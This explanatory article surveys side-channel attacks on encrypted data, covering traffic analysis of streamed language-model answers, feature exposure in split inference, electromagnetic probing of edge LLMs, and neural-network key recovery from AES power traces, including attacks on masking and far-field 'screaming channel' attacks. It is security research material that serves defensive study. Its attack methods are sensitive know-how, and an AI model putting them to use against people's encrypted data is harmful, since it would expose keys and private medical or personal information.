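# Deep-learning side-channel attacks on encrypted data and the limits of encryption in distributed inference

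## What encryption protects during distributed inference, and what stays observable

Inference is the use of a trained neural network, or model, to compute an output, such as a label for an image or an answer to a question. In distributed inference, the model runs on more than one machine, or on a machine other than the user's own. The user's data therefore crosses computer networks and sits on hardware that other people run, and encryption is the usual protection for it.

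A side-channel attack recovers information about encrypted data without breaking the encryption. The attacker measures a side channel, an observable by-product of a computation or transmission that depends on secret data. Examples are packet sizes, a program's running time, a chip's power draw and changes in encrypted memory. A trace is one recorded measurement, such as a power curve or a list of packet sizes and times. Traces are long and noisy, and people used to analyze them with hand-built statistics. Neural networks now do much of this work, after training on traces whose secrets the attacker already knows.

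### Four deployments

Take a patient who photographs a mole and asks a medical app whether it looks dangerous. The sensitive data here includes the photograph, the question, the answer, and the numbers that the network computes in between. Encryption can cover this data in three states: in transit between machines, in storage on a disk, and in use, while it sits in memory and a processor works on it. Data in use is the hard case, because a processor that multiplies two numbers ordinarily needs to have the numbers. (Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, is the exception, at a heavy cost in computation.)

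The app sends the photograph and question to a company's server over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. The server decrypts them and runs the whole model. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the entire prompt at once, then produces the answer one token at a time, computing each from everything before it. A long answer takes a while, so most services stream it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study of encrypted traffic to 28 language models, describes how a service sends each token, or a small batch, as soon as it is generated. The answer therefore leaves the server as a series of small encrypted messages instead of one large one.

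In **split inference**, the first layers of the network run on the patient's phone and the rest run on a server. The phone keeps the photograph and sends features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to text. The user's device turns each token of the question into a list of numbers, the cloud runs the large middle part of the model, and the device finishes the calculation and picks the next token. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher that also detects tampering, protects the features in transit. Li and colleagues state that it doesn't protect them from the cloud, which has to decrypt them to compute on them. The device also sends each chosen token back so that the cloud can check it and continue. The cloud therefore receives the answer token by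 token, although it never receives the question as text.

A model can be split across several edge devices, which are computers close to where the data arises. A clinic, for example, might divide a model's layers among a camera controller, a tablet and a small server, which pass features along. Encryption can cover every hop, but each device decrypts what it receives, computes, and encrypts the result again, so features are exposed in memory on all three devices. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of edge AI, that such devices have much less protection than centralized systems, and that nobody can guarantee which device will run a given application. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that limited processing power, memory and energy also restrict how much cryptography these devices can run.

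**An enclave on a rented machine.** Suppose a hospital rents a server and does not want the cloud company to read its patients' photographs. It can run the model in an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory is encrypted to keep the machine's operator from reading it. Before sending anything, the hospital's app can demand remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the enclave is running. The TLS connection then ends inside the enclave. The processor decrypts data as it reads it from memory and encrypts it again when writing it back, but the arithmetic still happens on plaintext inside the chip.

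| Deployment | In transit | In storage | In use | Where plaintext must exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model, streamed answer | TLS | Usually disk encryption, with the key in the provider's hands | No encryption on an ordinary server | The provider's server |
| Split inference | TLS or AES-GCM around the features | Depends on phone and server | No encryption on either side | Photograph on the phone, features on the server |
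| Several edge devices | Encryption on each hop, where the devices can afford it | Varies by device | Usually none | Features on every device in the chain |
| Enclave | TLS that ends inside the enclave | Encryption under a key that the enclave controls | Encrypted memory | Inside the processor |

### The guarantee of a secure cipher

Cryptographers define a cipher's security, called indistinguishability, by a game. An adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and gives them to a challenger, who encrypts one under a random key and returns the ciphertext c. The adversary then guesses 0 or 1. Let p₀ be the probability that the guess is 1 when c encrypts m₀, and p₁ the probability that it is 1 when c encrypts m₁. The cipher is secure if |p₀ − p₁| is negligible, something like 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for every adversary with realistic computing power. If the app's verdict on the mole is either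 "benign" or "cancer", both six letters long, then no feasible analysis of the ciphertext distinguishes them noticeably better than a coin toss.

Practical ciphers meet a stronger version, in which the adversary can also have messages of its choice encrypted under the same key. In the form given in Kobeissi's (2025) university lecture slides, *Chosen-Plaintext & Chosen-Ciphertext Attacks*, the adversary must be unable to tell real ciphertexts from random strings of the same length. A deterministic cipher, which always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, fails this test because an observer can recognise repeats. TLS avoids the problem by mixing a fresh number into the encryption of each record. Memory encryption without fresh numbers exposes repeated values, which is a large part of the problem with enclaves.

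This definition applies only to messages "of equal length", so it allows a cipher to reveal how long a message is. Without that restriction, no practical cipher would qualify. Even the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length and which no amount of computing can break, reveals the message's length, since a one-letter ciphertext cannot have come from a two-letter message. A cipher could hide length completely only by padding every message to the size of the longest one possible, which would be very wasteful for a system that carries both photographs and single words.

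### Length, timing, direction and emissions

McDonald and Bar Or give the rule for modern TLS encryption in one line:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. The TLS 1.3 standard, which the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards) reissued in 2026, shows where the constant comes from. TLS cuts data into records of at most 16,384 bytes. The length of an encrypted record is the length of the content, plus any padding, plus one byte for the type of content, plus whatever the cipher adds. For AES-GCM the cipher adds 16 bytes, so without padding C is 17. A record containing only "benign" is 23 bytes long and so is one containing "cancer", but one containing "malignant" is 26. The eavesdropper does not have to work this out from the packets, since each record starts with an unencrypted header that includes the length.

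A real service wraps each token in formatting that adds bytes. If the formatting is always the same, the three-byte difference remains. Ciphers that use fixed 16-byte blocks would round the lengths up and obscure the difference, but the common TLS 1.3 ciphers do not round.

Message lengths reveal much more when a service streams its answers. An answer that arrives in one piece reveals its total length and little else, but if the service sends one token per record, an eavesdropper learns the length of every token, in order. In the split-inference system of Li and colleagues, the cloud can save bandwidth by returning scores only for the vocabulary of the user's language, which shrinks these replies by up to 67.4%. The size of a reply would then reveal the user's language setting to an eavesdropper, unless the system padded its replies to a common size.

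TLS lets a sender append zeros to any record before encryption, and an eavesdropper cannot directly see how much of the record is padding. The sender can also transmit records with no content to hide idle periods. But padding is optional, and the IETF standard does not specify when or how much to pad. The IETF warns that strong defences against traffic analysis will probably slow transmission and increase its volume. Padding may also leak information, because if a server takes longer to process real content than zeros, its response time can reveal the proportion of each.

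Padding does not hide the timing or direction of records. The gaps between streamed records partly reflect how long the server took to compute each token. If the photograph is two megabytes, the patient's phone sends at least 128 full records, and after a pause the server sends back a series of small ones. Without decrypting anything, an observer could reasonably guess that the patient uploaded an image and received a written reply of a certain length. Packets also carry the network addresses of both ends, and until recently a TLS connection usually sent the server's name unencrypted. The IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* extension hides that name among a group of servers that look alike from outside, but it does not change the sizes and times of the records that follow.

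The last kind of leak comes from the hardware. A processor's current changes with the values it handles, and changing currents produce electromagnetic fields. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a loop-shaped probe against the underside of the circuit board, beneath the processor. They recorded the last large computation before each token appears, which lasts about 22.5 milliseconds and produces about 11.25 million samples per trace. Using a neural network trained on such traces, they identified words the model was generating and recovered the approximate meaning of users' prompts.

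This model ran entirely on the device, as people often recommend for privacy. It sent no data that could be intercepted, so encrypting transmissions would have made no difference. However, the researchers fixed the processor's clock speed to get a stable signal, and an ordinary device would probably be harder to read.

### Observers and results

The network eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, and can see packet lengths, times, directions and addresses. The IETF designed TLS to withstand an attacker with complete control of the network, who can alter and inject packets. Most traffic-analysis attacks assume a much weaker eavesdropper, who only needs to record the size and timing of the traffic.

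The machine operator runs the hardware. Wingarz and colleagues distinguish the operator from the user and from the service provider, which creates and deploys the model, though at the edge one person may fill all three roles. On an ordinary server, the operator can read the patient's photograph from memory. An enclave prevents this, but the operator still controls the machine around it and can time the enclave's work and watch its encrypted memory change.

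A person near the device can measure its power draw or electromagnetic field. This matters most at the edge, where devices often sit in public or poorly guarded places. Enclaves may not prevent this. Sen and Dasgupta list enclaves among the mitigations for physical attacks, including side-channel attacks, but acknowledge that they remain vulnerable to some side channels and that many of the smallest devices do not fully support them.

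The receiving server does not need a side channel because it holds the key and decrypts the data. In split inference, it receives features instead of the photograph, so the protection depends on how hard it is to reconstruct the input from those features, regardless of how strong the network cipher is. Researchers call this reconstruction feature inversion.

An attack can have three kinds of result. In **key recovery**, the attacker learns the encryption key and can decrypt everything encrypted under it. If the key protects a disk, the attacker gets every photograph on the disk. If it is the current secret of a TLS connection, the IETF notes that the attacker can compute all later traffic secrets on that connection until the two sides do a new key exchange. Traffic sent under earlier keys stays safe if both sides have deleted those keys.

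In **input reconstruction**, the attacker recovers an approximation of the data without the key, such as a blurred image of the mole or a sentence close to the one the app wrote. In **attribute inference**, the attacker learns one fact about the data, such as its topic. McDonald and Bar Or's attack, for example, uses the sizes and times of encrypted records to flag conversations about a chosen subject, but recovers none of the words. This can still do harm, because an insurer or a hostile government may want to know only that a particular person has been asking about cancer.

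None of these attacks breaks the cipher. The adversary in the security game sees only the ciphertext c, but a side-channel attacker also has a trace that depends on the key or the message in ways the game leaves out. McDonald and Bar Or say that their attack exploits what TLS reveals by design, not a cryptographic flaw. Key recovery from a power curve also leaves AES working as specified, since the attacker extracts the key from the hardware's power use and then decrypts normally.

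A stronger cipher therefore helps little against these attacks. A longer key makes an attacker with a probe do some extra work to recover the additional bytes. It does nothing to stop the network eavesdropper, because every record in the patient's conversation would stay the same length if the medical app moved from 128-bit to 256-bit AES-GCM.

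## How a neural network learns to read a trace

Most learned side-channel attacks have two phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker collects traces whose secrets they already know and trains a model on them. In the attack phase, they record the victim's traces and run the model on them.

To attack a physical device, the attacker usually gets a second copy, loads it with their own keys or data, and measures it many thousands of times. Ideally, according to Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026) in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, the copy is identical to the target, runs the same algorithm, and processes secrets that the attacker fully controls. An eavesdropper on a cloud service needs no copy because they can query the same server as the victim. With the medical app, the attacker can open an account, ask about known subjects and record the encrypted replies.

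Each training example pairs a trace t with a label s, the secret to be inferred from it. The network takes t as input and outputs a probability for every possible label. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probability to the correct labels. The trained network approximates p(s | t), the probability of each secret given the trace.

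Some attackers skip profiling, so they don't need a copy of the device. In correlation power analysis, a statistical method from 2004, the attacker predicts how much power the chip should draw under each candidate key and keeps the candidate whose predictions best match the victim's traces. But Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025), in *It's Not Just a Phase*, note that direct attacks like this may need millions of traces against a real-world target, while a good profiled model may need only one.

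### Three kinds of output

The simplest kind of output is a classification, in which the network assigns a probability to each possibility on a fixed list, such as the 256 values of a byte or a dozen conversation topics.

A network can also estimate a continuous value from inside the computation and leave a separate step to work out the secret. Bursztein and colleagues did this with a chip that runs AES in a dedicated circuit and leaks very little. The networks they trained as classifiers mostly predicted the same two values whatever the trace, so they trained a network to output sixteen numbers, each estimating how many bits of one byte changed in the last round of encryption. They then ran correlation power analysis, an older method, on these numbers, which carried a stronger signal than the raw trace. At some probe positions, this recovered the full key of a second chip, measured in another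 room, after roughly 660,000 traces.

The most ambitious output is a reconstruction of the whole input. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, list the confidential inputs of machine-learning models among the secrets that researchers have extracted from power traces. A trace rarely determines every pixel of an image, so the attacker can fill the gaps with a prior, a model of what such images usually look like. Bayes' rule says how to combine the two:

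p(x | h) ∝ p(h | x) p(x)

Here x is a candidate input and h is the attacker's observation. p(h | x) is how likely that observation is if the input is x, p(x) is how common such inputs are, and ∝ means "proportional to". A generative network trained on many similar images or texts can estimate p(x).

Suppose a trace reveals the size and darkness of the patient's mole but nothing about its border. An image with a smooth border and one with a ragged border then fit h equally well, so only the prior distinguishes them. If nine in ten of the training photographs show smooth borders, the smooth version is nine times as probable, and a method that returns the most probable image will draw a smooth border for every patient. It will be wrong for every patient with a ragged border, the feature that makes a mole look dangerous. The false border will look as sharp as the rest of the picture, and a better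 image generator will make it more convincing.

One check is to run the same generator on a trace from someone else's photograph. If the result resembles the patient's photograph nearly as closely, most of the resemblance came from the generator's prior rather than the trace. Key recovery mostly avoids this problem because keys are random, so every value is equally likely beforehand, and the attacker can test a recovered key by decrypting something with it.

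### Adding up weak evidence

One trace from a noisy chip barely changes the probabilities. Poudel and Rahimi (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset*, trained several models on ASCAD, a public collection of electromagnetic traces from a small microcontroller running AES. Their convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along its input, picked the right value out of 256 for only 0.81% of the test traces, compared with 0.39% for random guessing. It still identified the correct key byte after about 65 traces, because the same key byte had influenced all of them.

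The attacker knows the data that went into each encryption, so each candidate key byte k implies a particular internal value sᵢ(k) for trace i. The attacker looks up the probability that the network gave to that value, takes its logarithm and adds up the results:

score(k) = Σᵢ log p(sᵢ(k) | tᵢ)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but avoids numbers too small for a computer to store. The attack selects the candidate with the highest score.

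Suppose the right value gains 0.05 on a particular rival with each trace, on average, and that this gain has a standard deviation of 0.5. In any single trace the noise is ten times as large as the signal. After n traces the expected lead is 0.05n, but its standard deviation is only 0.5√n, because random errors partly cancel. A lead of four standard deviations therefore takes

n = (4 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 1,600 traces.

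The expected lead is then 80, with a standard deviation of 20. If the lead follows a bell curve, a given rival will still be ahead about once in 30,000 attacks, and the chance that any of the 255 rivals is ahead is below 1%. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces needed, to 6,400. This is one reason designers add noise to cryptographic chips, though an attacker who can keep measuring the same key can eventually collect enough traces to overcome it.

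The calculation assumes that, for a given key, the noise in one trace is independent of the noise in the others. Noise with a common cause, such as a probe that sits slightly out of position for the whole session, doesn't cancel. If the noise in any two traces had a correlation of just 0.01, 1,600 traces would give a lead of about one standard deviation instead of four, and more traces would hardly improve it.

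The secret also has to stay the same across traces. A device may use one key for millions of encryptions, but the patient's photograph normally goes through the model once. To recover it, an attacker has to find repeated evidence within that single run, for example in the many operations that reuse the same pixels, or rely more on the prior.

### The rank of the correct key

Because accuracy on single traces is so uninformative, researchers measure key rank. They sort the 256 candidates by score and note the position of the correct one, counting from zero. Random guessing gives an average rank of 127.5. Guessing entropy, the usual published figure, is the average rank over many repeated attacks. *Strive to Fail* (Rezaeezade, 2026), a doctoral thesis on testing chips with deep learning, uses the average of 100 attacks.

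Accuracy can be misleadingly high. Attackers often train a network to predict how many of a byte's eight bits are 1, since power draw tends to follow that number. Exactly four bits are 1 in 70 of the 256 possible bytes, so a network can reach 27% accuracy by always answering "four", without learning anything about the key.

A rank slightly above zero can still expose the key. AES-128 has a sixteen-byte key, and the attacker repeats the procedure for each byte. If the correct value is among the top three every time, only 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, keys remain, and an ordinary computer can try them all in seconds.

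The other common measure is the number of traces needed to rank the correct key first. According to Rezaeezade, the international testing standard ISO/IEC 17825 requires that specified side-channel tests find no flaw in 10,000 or 100,000 traces, depending on the security level.

### Template attacks and what networks add

Before neural networks, the usual profiled method was the template attack, which attackers still use. *Guess My Weight* (2026), which uses templates to steal the weights of a neural network, describes the classical form. The attacker chooses a few points in the trace where the leak is strong. For each possible secret, they calculate the average measurement at each point and how the measurements vary together, which gives a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions. In the attack phase, they choose the secret whose curve makes the victim's trace most likely.

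*When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that a template estimates p(t | s), the probability of the trace given the secret, while a network estimates p(s | t) directly. If all secrets are equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the two proportional, so the attacker can add up template scores over traces, as with network scores.

Templates are hard to build for long traces. A trace in the basic version of ASCAD has 700 measurements, and describing how they vary together takes 245,350 numbers. The training set has 50,000 traces, or about 195 for each value of the byte, which is far too few to estimate those numbers separately for each value. Attackers work around this by assuming the noise is the same for every value, or by discarding most of the trace.

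Misalignment is the other difficulty. If a chip inserts random delays, a leak at the 300th measurement in one trace may be at the 340th in the next, and a template will compare the wrong points. A convolutional network applies the same detectors along the whole trace, so it can recognise a pattern that has moved. *Convolutional Neural Networks with Data Augmentation against Jitter-Based Countermeasures* (Cagli, Dumas and Prouff, 2017) showed that such networks could attack misaligned traces without anyone first realigning them or picking out the informative points. Training on artificially distorted copies of the traces as well improved the results significantly.

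Simpler models can be nearly as useful when the traces are well aligned and the attacker knows where to look. Poudel and Rahimi compared a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, with two kinds of neural network. One was a residual network, a convolutional network with shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train.

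| Model | Measurements used per trace | Training time, fixed key | Traces to find the byte, fixed key | Traces to find the byte, varying keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All | 9 seconds | About 492 | About 750 |
| Random forest | Best 100 | 5 seconds | About 200 | About 470 |
| Support vector machine | Best 100 | 56 minutes | About 320 | About 320 |
| Convolutional network | All | 2.6 hours | About 65 | Failed |
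| Residual network | All | 1.6 hours | About 110 | 30 |

The random forest on 100 chosen measurements needed three times as many traces as the convolutional network but trained in five seconds. An attacker who can record 200 traces as easily as 65 has little reason to wait for the network to train. The networks were also sensitive to their settings. When Poudel and Rahimi doubled the batch size, the number of traces a network processes between adjustments to its weights, the convolutional network needed almost 180 traces instead of 65.

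Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Template Attacks vs. Machine Learning Revisited and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lerman, Poussier and colleagues used simulated traces and found that extra measurements do not increase the number of traces a template attack needs if the templates are perfect. Real templates contain errors, and machine learning becomes more attractive as those errors grow. In *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks for Side-channel Analysis*, Picek, Samiotis and colleagues found that convolutional networks were more accurate than other machine-learning methods in several scenarios, though often not by enough to justify the extra effort. In *Keep It Unsupervised*, Boussam and Calleja Albillos (2025) re-examined a 2021 deep-learning attack that had recovered every bit of a key without labelled traces, and concluded that more conventional tools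 would work equally well.

Networks also get more human help than published results suggest. Rezaeezade points out that analysts often give the network only a short window of the trace, chosen because earlier statistical tests showed a leak there.

### What the networks learn

A successful attack shows that a device leaks, but not where or how, which a designer needs to know to fix the leak. Karayalçin and colleagues looked inside networks that had successfully attacked devices protected by masking, which here split each secret value into two random shares. Such a network has to combine the leaks from both shares without being given the shares' values, even during training.

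On one public dataset, a network learned in two jumps. Its performance on new traces started to rise after about 15 passes through the training data, levelled off around pass 40, and rose again between passes 70 and 85. After the first jump, the network could distinguish secret values with many 1 bits from values with few. After the second, it could also tell whether the number of 1 bits was even or odd.

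The researchers then plotted the network's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce, and found a grid. One axis tracked the number of 1 bits in one share, and the other axis the number in the other share. This explains the second jump. The device combines the shares by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, so the secret has an even number of 1 bits exactly when the shares' counts are both even or both odd.

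To test this interpretation, the researchers held one direction of the grid near its extreme, as if one share were all zeros. The output then followed the other share, and they could estimate the hidden shares for individual traces. Many devices reuse the same random mask for all the bytes of a key, so an attacker who has broken one byte could use this method to break the others much more easily. The method worked less well on ASCAD, where the network relied mainly on the two lowest bits of each value and the researchers could not extract the masks accurately.

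In *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*, Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025) asked which moments in a trace reveal the secret. A common test is to blank out one measurement and see whether the network's prediction changes. This misses redundant leaks, because if two measurements carry the same information, the network can do without either one and both look harmless. Gammell and colleagues instead train a network to predict the secret while an opponent with a limited budget blanks out measurements to stop it. The opponent learns to target the measurements that leak. Such tools can catch leaks that experts miss. They note that the team that released the ASCAD data overlooked several internal values in its first analysis of the leaks, which a later group found.

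### Where trained networks fail

No two chips are identical, and a network can learn the peculiarities of the one it trained on. Most published attacks train and test on the same device, as Rezaeezade observes, which hides this problem. Same-device testing is useful for measuring the worst case, but it overstates the danger from an attacker who has only a copy of the target device. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), a study of eavesdropping through phone hardware, cites earlier work showing that such tests can overstate accuracy tenfold.

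*s-MDM* (Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin, 2026) tested how the number of training boards affects an attack, using four circuit boards of the same model. A network trained on one board never reliably found the key byte on the fourth. A network trained on two boards found it reliably after 586 traces, and one trained on three did so after 109.

They then attacked a different board, measuring its power supply directly instead of recording its electromagnetic field. Its signal was more than ten times as strong as that of any training board, yet the three-board network did worse than chance, with average ranks of 146, 239 and 244 in three runs. Ranks that bad mean that the patterns the network had learned were misleading on the new board. When the researchers added synthetic traces that imitated a wider range of devices, the average rank fell to between 0.4 and 3.3. On the fourth identical board, real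 traces from a third board helped more than the synthetic ones. The result is promising but far from settled, since it comes from only one unfamiliar target and three runs.

Bursztein and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied training data. Teams in Munich and Zurich each measured their own chip with their own equipment and positioned the probe by eye. Networks trained on one team's traces detected leaks in the other's, though more weakly. Training on traces from many probe positions worked better than training on about five times as much data from the single best position, except on traces taken at exactly that position on the original chip.

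Closed-world tests, in which every test example belongs to a category the attacker trained on, can overstate an attack's success in a different way. They are realistic for a key byte, which must have one of 256 values, but not for the medical app. A network trained on ten skin conditions will assign one of the ten to every trace, even when the user's photo shows none of them. The cases an attacker is looking for are also rare in the real world, so most detections can be false alarms even when accuracy is high.

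A network may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the experiment but has nothing to do with the secret. If researchers record all the cancer conversations in the morning and all the others at night, a network can score well by detecting how busy the server is. Recording the conversations in random order removes that clue.

ASCAD's fixed-key version allows a subtler shortcut. All its training and test traces come from the same key, so the known input byte alone determines the label. A network could in principle learn to read the input, which is not secret, and still rank the correct key first, but it would fail on a device with any other key. Poudel and Rahimi attribute their convolutional network's failure on varying keys to the difficulty of training deep networks, and the residual network's success supports this explanation. A shortcut in the fixed-key result is another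 possible explanation, which they did not test. The direct test would be to run the network trained on one key, unchanged, on traces from another.

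## Recovering keys from power and electromagnetic measurements

A chip stores and moves bits by switching transistors, and each switch takes a little electrical charge. In CMOS, the technology behind nearly all processors, the power draw is roughly

P = αCV²f + IV

where α is the fraction of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the electrical load of the switching parts, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and I is the current that leaks through idle transistors. While the clock and voltage stay fixed, most of the variation from one moment to the next comes from α, which depends on the data. Suppose a memory location holds the letter "b" (01100010) and a program overwrites it with "e" (01100101). Three bits flip. If the program writes "b" again instead, no bits flip and the chip draws slightly less current.

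The Hamming distance is the number of flipped bits. The Hamming weight, which is the number of 1s in a value, is a cruder model that ignores the previous value. It works well on chips that reset their data wires to zero before each new value, because each 1 then causes one flip. Sanjaya and colleagues also describe finer models. In one, a change from 0 to 1 draws more power than the reverse. In another, each bit has its own weight, which the attacker fits to measurements taken under a known key. A neural network can learn any of these relationships from its training traces. This helps with chips like the one in ASCAD, the public trace collection, where the lowest bits of each byte leak most.

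### From one key byte to sixteen

AES, the standard symmetric cipher, encrypts 16 bytes at a time, in ten rounds if the key has 128 bits. It first combines each plaintext byte p with one key byte k by XOR, then replaces the result using the S-box, a fixed public table of 256 entries. The chip now holds

v = S(p ⊕ k)

Attackers usually target this substitution step because v depends on only one unknown byte, which leaves 256 candidates to test. A few steps later AES mixes bytes together, so each value depends on at least four key bytes, which have more than four billion possible combinations.

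The table also separates key candidates that would otherwise look alike. Suppose p is "b", which is 98 as a number, and k is 49. The XOR gives 83, which the table turns into 237. For the candidate 48, which differs from 49 in one bit, the XOR gives 82, which the table turns into 0. The two XOR results contain four 1s and three 1s, a difference that is hard to detect in a noisy trace, but the table's outputs contain six and none.

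To recover a key byte, the attacker records traces of many encryptions with known plaintexts. The network predicts an intermediate value of the cipher from each trace, and the attacker scores each candidate byte by how well the values it implies match these predictions across all the traces. The implied values change with the plaintext, and only the true key byte consistently implies values that the traces support.

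The attacker can recover the other fifteen key bytes from the same traces, because every encryption performs all sixteen look-ups. This means scoring 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidate byte values instead of 2¹²⁸ keys. An attacker who sees only ciphertexts can work backwards from the last round, which Bursztein and colleagues attacked.

Some bytes are harder to recover than others. Gammell and Roy (2026) point out in *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* that per-byte accuracy only bounds full-key accuracy. A network that recovers each byte with 99% accuracy gets all sixteen right between 84% and 99% of the time, depending on how often its mistakes on different bytes fall on the same traces.

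The attacker can also finish an incomplete attack by trying candidate keys in order of likelihood. Guillaume, Pelcat and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Screaming-Channel Attacks*, found that a four-core desktop computer takes about five minutes to find a key ranked around 2³², an hour at 2³⁵ and a day at 2³⁹.

### Single-trace attacks on ASCAD

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI released the ASCAD dataset so that researchers could compare attacks on the same data, and Benadjila, Prouff and colleagues described it in a 2020 journal article. The target is an ATMega8515, a simple 8-bit microcontroller running masked AES in software. The fixed-key version has 50,000 training traces and 10,000 attack traces, and the varying-key version has 200,000 and 100,000. Most studies attack the third key byte because the implementation leaves the first two unmasked. According to Poudel and Rahimi, the original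 experiments showed that a convolutional network does better with wide pattern detectors, spanning 11 measurements, than with several layers of narrow ones.

Later networks needed far fewer traces. These are the figures that Gammell and Roy compiled, together with their own:

| Attack | Input | Traces needed, fixed key | Traces needed, varying keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| PART (2021) | Whole trace | – | 8 |
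| EFSS, with a plain fully connected network (2022) | Resampled trace | 5.6, average of 14 bytes | 1.4, average of 14 bytes |
| EstraNet (2024) | Long section of the trace | 13 | 5 |
| Gammell and Roy (2026) | Whole trace | 1.004 | 1.000 |

By 2022, a simple network could break ASCAD with a handful of traces, as the EFSS row shows. With a fixed key, it needed 2 traces for the easiest byte and 20 for the hardest. A convolutional network in the same study recovered some bytes from one trace but could not recover others from 3,000.

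Gammell and Roy's main contribution is an attack that needs less preparation. Researchers usually work out by hand where one key byte leaks, then crop each trace to about 1% of its length. Gammell and Roy use the whole trace and recover all sixteen bytes with one standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They cut the trace into consecutive pieces, turn each piece into a list of numbers, and add sixteen extra lists, one for each key byte. The transformer can update each extra list with information from any part of the trace. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card.

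Gammell and Roy acknowledge that their comparison with earlier attacks is loose because they did not match the amount of tuning or computation. Their pipeline also required human judgment. On a third public dataset, from a 2018 code-breaking contest, predicting the whole value of v worked badly, so they switched to predicting its individual bits. More importantly, ASCAD's training and attack traces come from the same slow, simple chip, measured with a probe close by. Training on one device and attacking another is harder, although *Systematic Literature Review of EM-SCA Attacks on Encryption* (2024) includes a learned attack that adapted to new devices and needed fewer than 230 electromagnetic traces.

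### Why masking depends on noise

To mask a one-bit secret x, the chip picks a random bit m for each encryption and works with two shares, m and y = x ⊕ m. The shares are equal if x is 0 and different if x is 1. In both cases each share is 1 half the time, so the average power while the chip processes either share alone does not depend on x.

Measurements from the two moments together do reveal x. When x is 0, they tend to be both high or both low. When x is 1, one tends to be high and the other low. An attacker can subtract the average from each measurement and multiply the results. The product tends to be positive when x is 0 and negative when x is 1. Researchers call this second-order leakage.

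Multiplying the measurements also multiplies their noise. Suppose a 1 raises the measurement by one unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ units. Without masking, the attacker needs about σ² traces to average the noise down to the size of the difference between 0 and 1. With two shares, the average product is +¼ or −¼, a difference of half a unit, and the noise in each product has a standard deviation of about σ², so the attacker needs about 4σ⁴ traces. When σ is large, each further share multiplies the number of traces by about 4σ².

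| Shares | Traces when σ = 1 | Traces when σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One (no masking) | 1 | 100 |
| Two | 6 | 40,000 |
| Three | 31 | 16 million |

A reliable attack needs perhaps sixteen times as many traces as each cell shows, to bring the difference to four standard deviations. On a noisy chip, one extra share can increase the measuring time from an afternoon to years. On a quiet chip, it adds very little work for the attacker, which is probably why a network can defeat ASCAD's masking with one trace.

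A classical attacker also has to find the two moments. Even a cropped ASCAD trace contains 244,650 possible pairs, and a trace a hundred times as long contains about ten thousand times as many.

A network can be trained without the moments or the masks, because its training label is v, which the attacker calculates from the known plaintext and key. The network takes the whole trace as input and can combine distant measurements in its inner layers, and training strengthens the combinations that help to predict v. Progress can take a while to start, because recognizing one share doesn't improve the predictions until the network has also found something about the other. Karayalçin and colleagues connect this delay to Masure and colleagues' finding that networks trained on masked chips often make no progress at first and then improve suddenly. The grid inside Karayalçin and colleagues' network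 showed that, after this improvement, a network can track the shares separately and combine them.

Desynchronization adds random delays that misalign the traces, so the leak appears at a different time in each one. Suppose the substitution can happen at any of ten moments. An attacker who looks at one fixed moment finds the signal in only a tenth of the traces, so the average difference shrinks to a tenth and the attack needs 100 times as many traces. Adding up the measurements from all ten moments in each trace keeps the whole signal but collects ten times the noise variance, so the attack needs only ten times as many traces. Realigning the traces, or using convolutional networks as Cagli, Dumas and Prouff did, can remove most of the remaining increase. EstraNet is a transformer whose output is meant to stay the same when the trace shifts.

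Delays and masking protect a chip better together than separately, because the attacker then has to find two moments in a noisy trace, and the timing of both varies. Gammell and Roy tested only masking, so their single-trace results don't show how well their transformer would work against a chip that uses both.

### Keys from wireless chips at a distance

Probes for electromagnetic attacks usually sit a few millimetres from the chip, which limits who can use them. Many edge devices, however, have a processor and a radio on the same chip. Electrical activity from the processor reaches the radio, which amplifies and broadcasts it along with its normal signal. Camurati (2018) called this a "screaming channel" and used templates to recover a full AES key from the nRF52832, a common Bluetooth chip, at a distance of 10 metres. Camurati (2020), in *Understanding Screaming Channels*, trained on one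 chip through a cable and attacked another over the air from 15 metres in an office.

The signal is weak, so attackers often make the victim repeat each encryption hundreds of times and average the results. According to *Advanced Far Field EM Side Channel Attack on AES* (2021), an earlier neural network needed about 400 traces at 15 metres when each encryption ran 1,000 times, or 400,000 encryptions in all. Without repetition, it needed 10,000 traces. The 2021 paper describes this as too inefficient and trains its own networks on traces from a cable. Guillaume and colleagues note that this line of work measured recovery of only one key byte.

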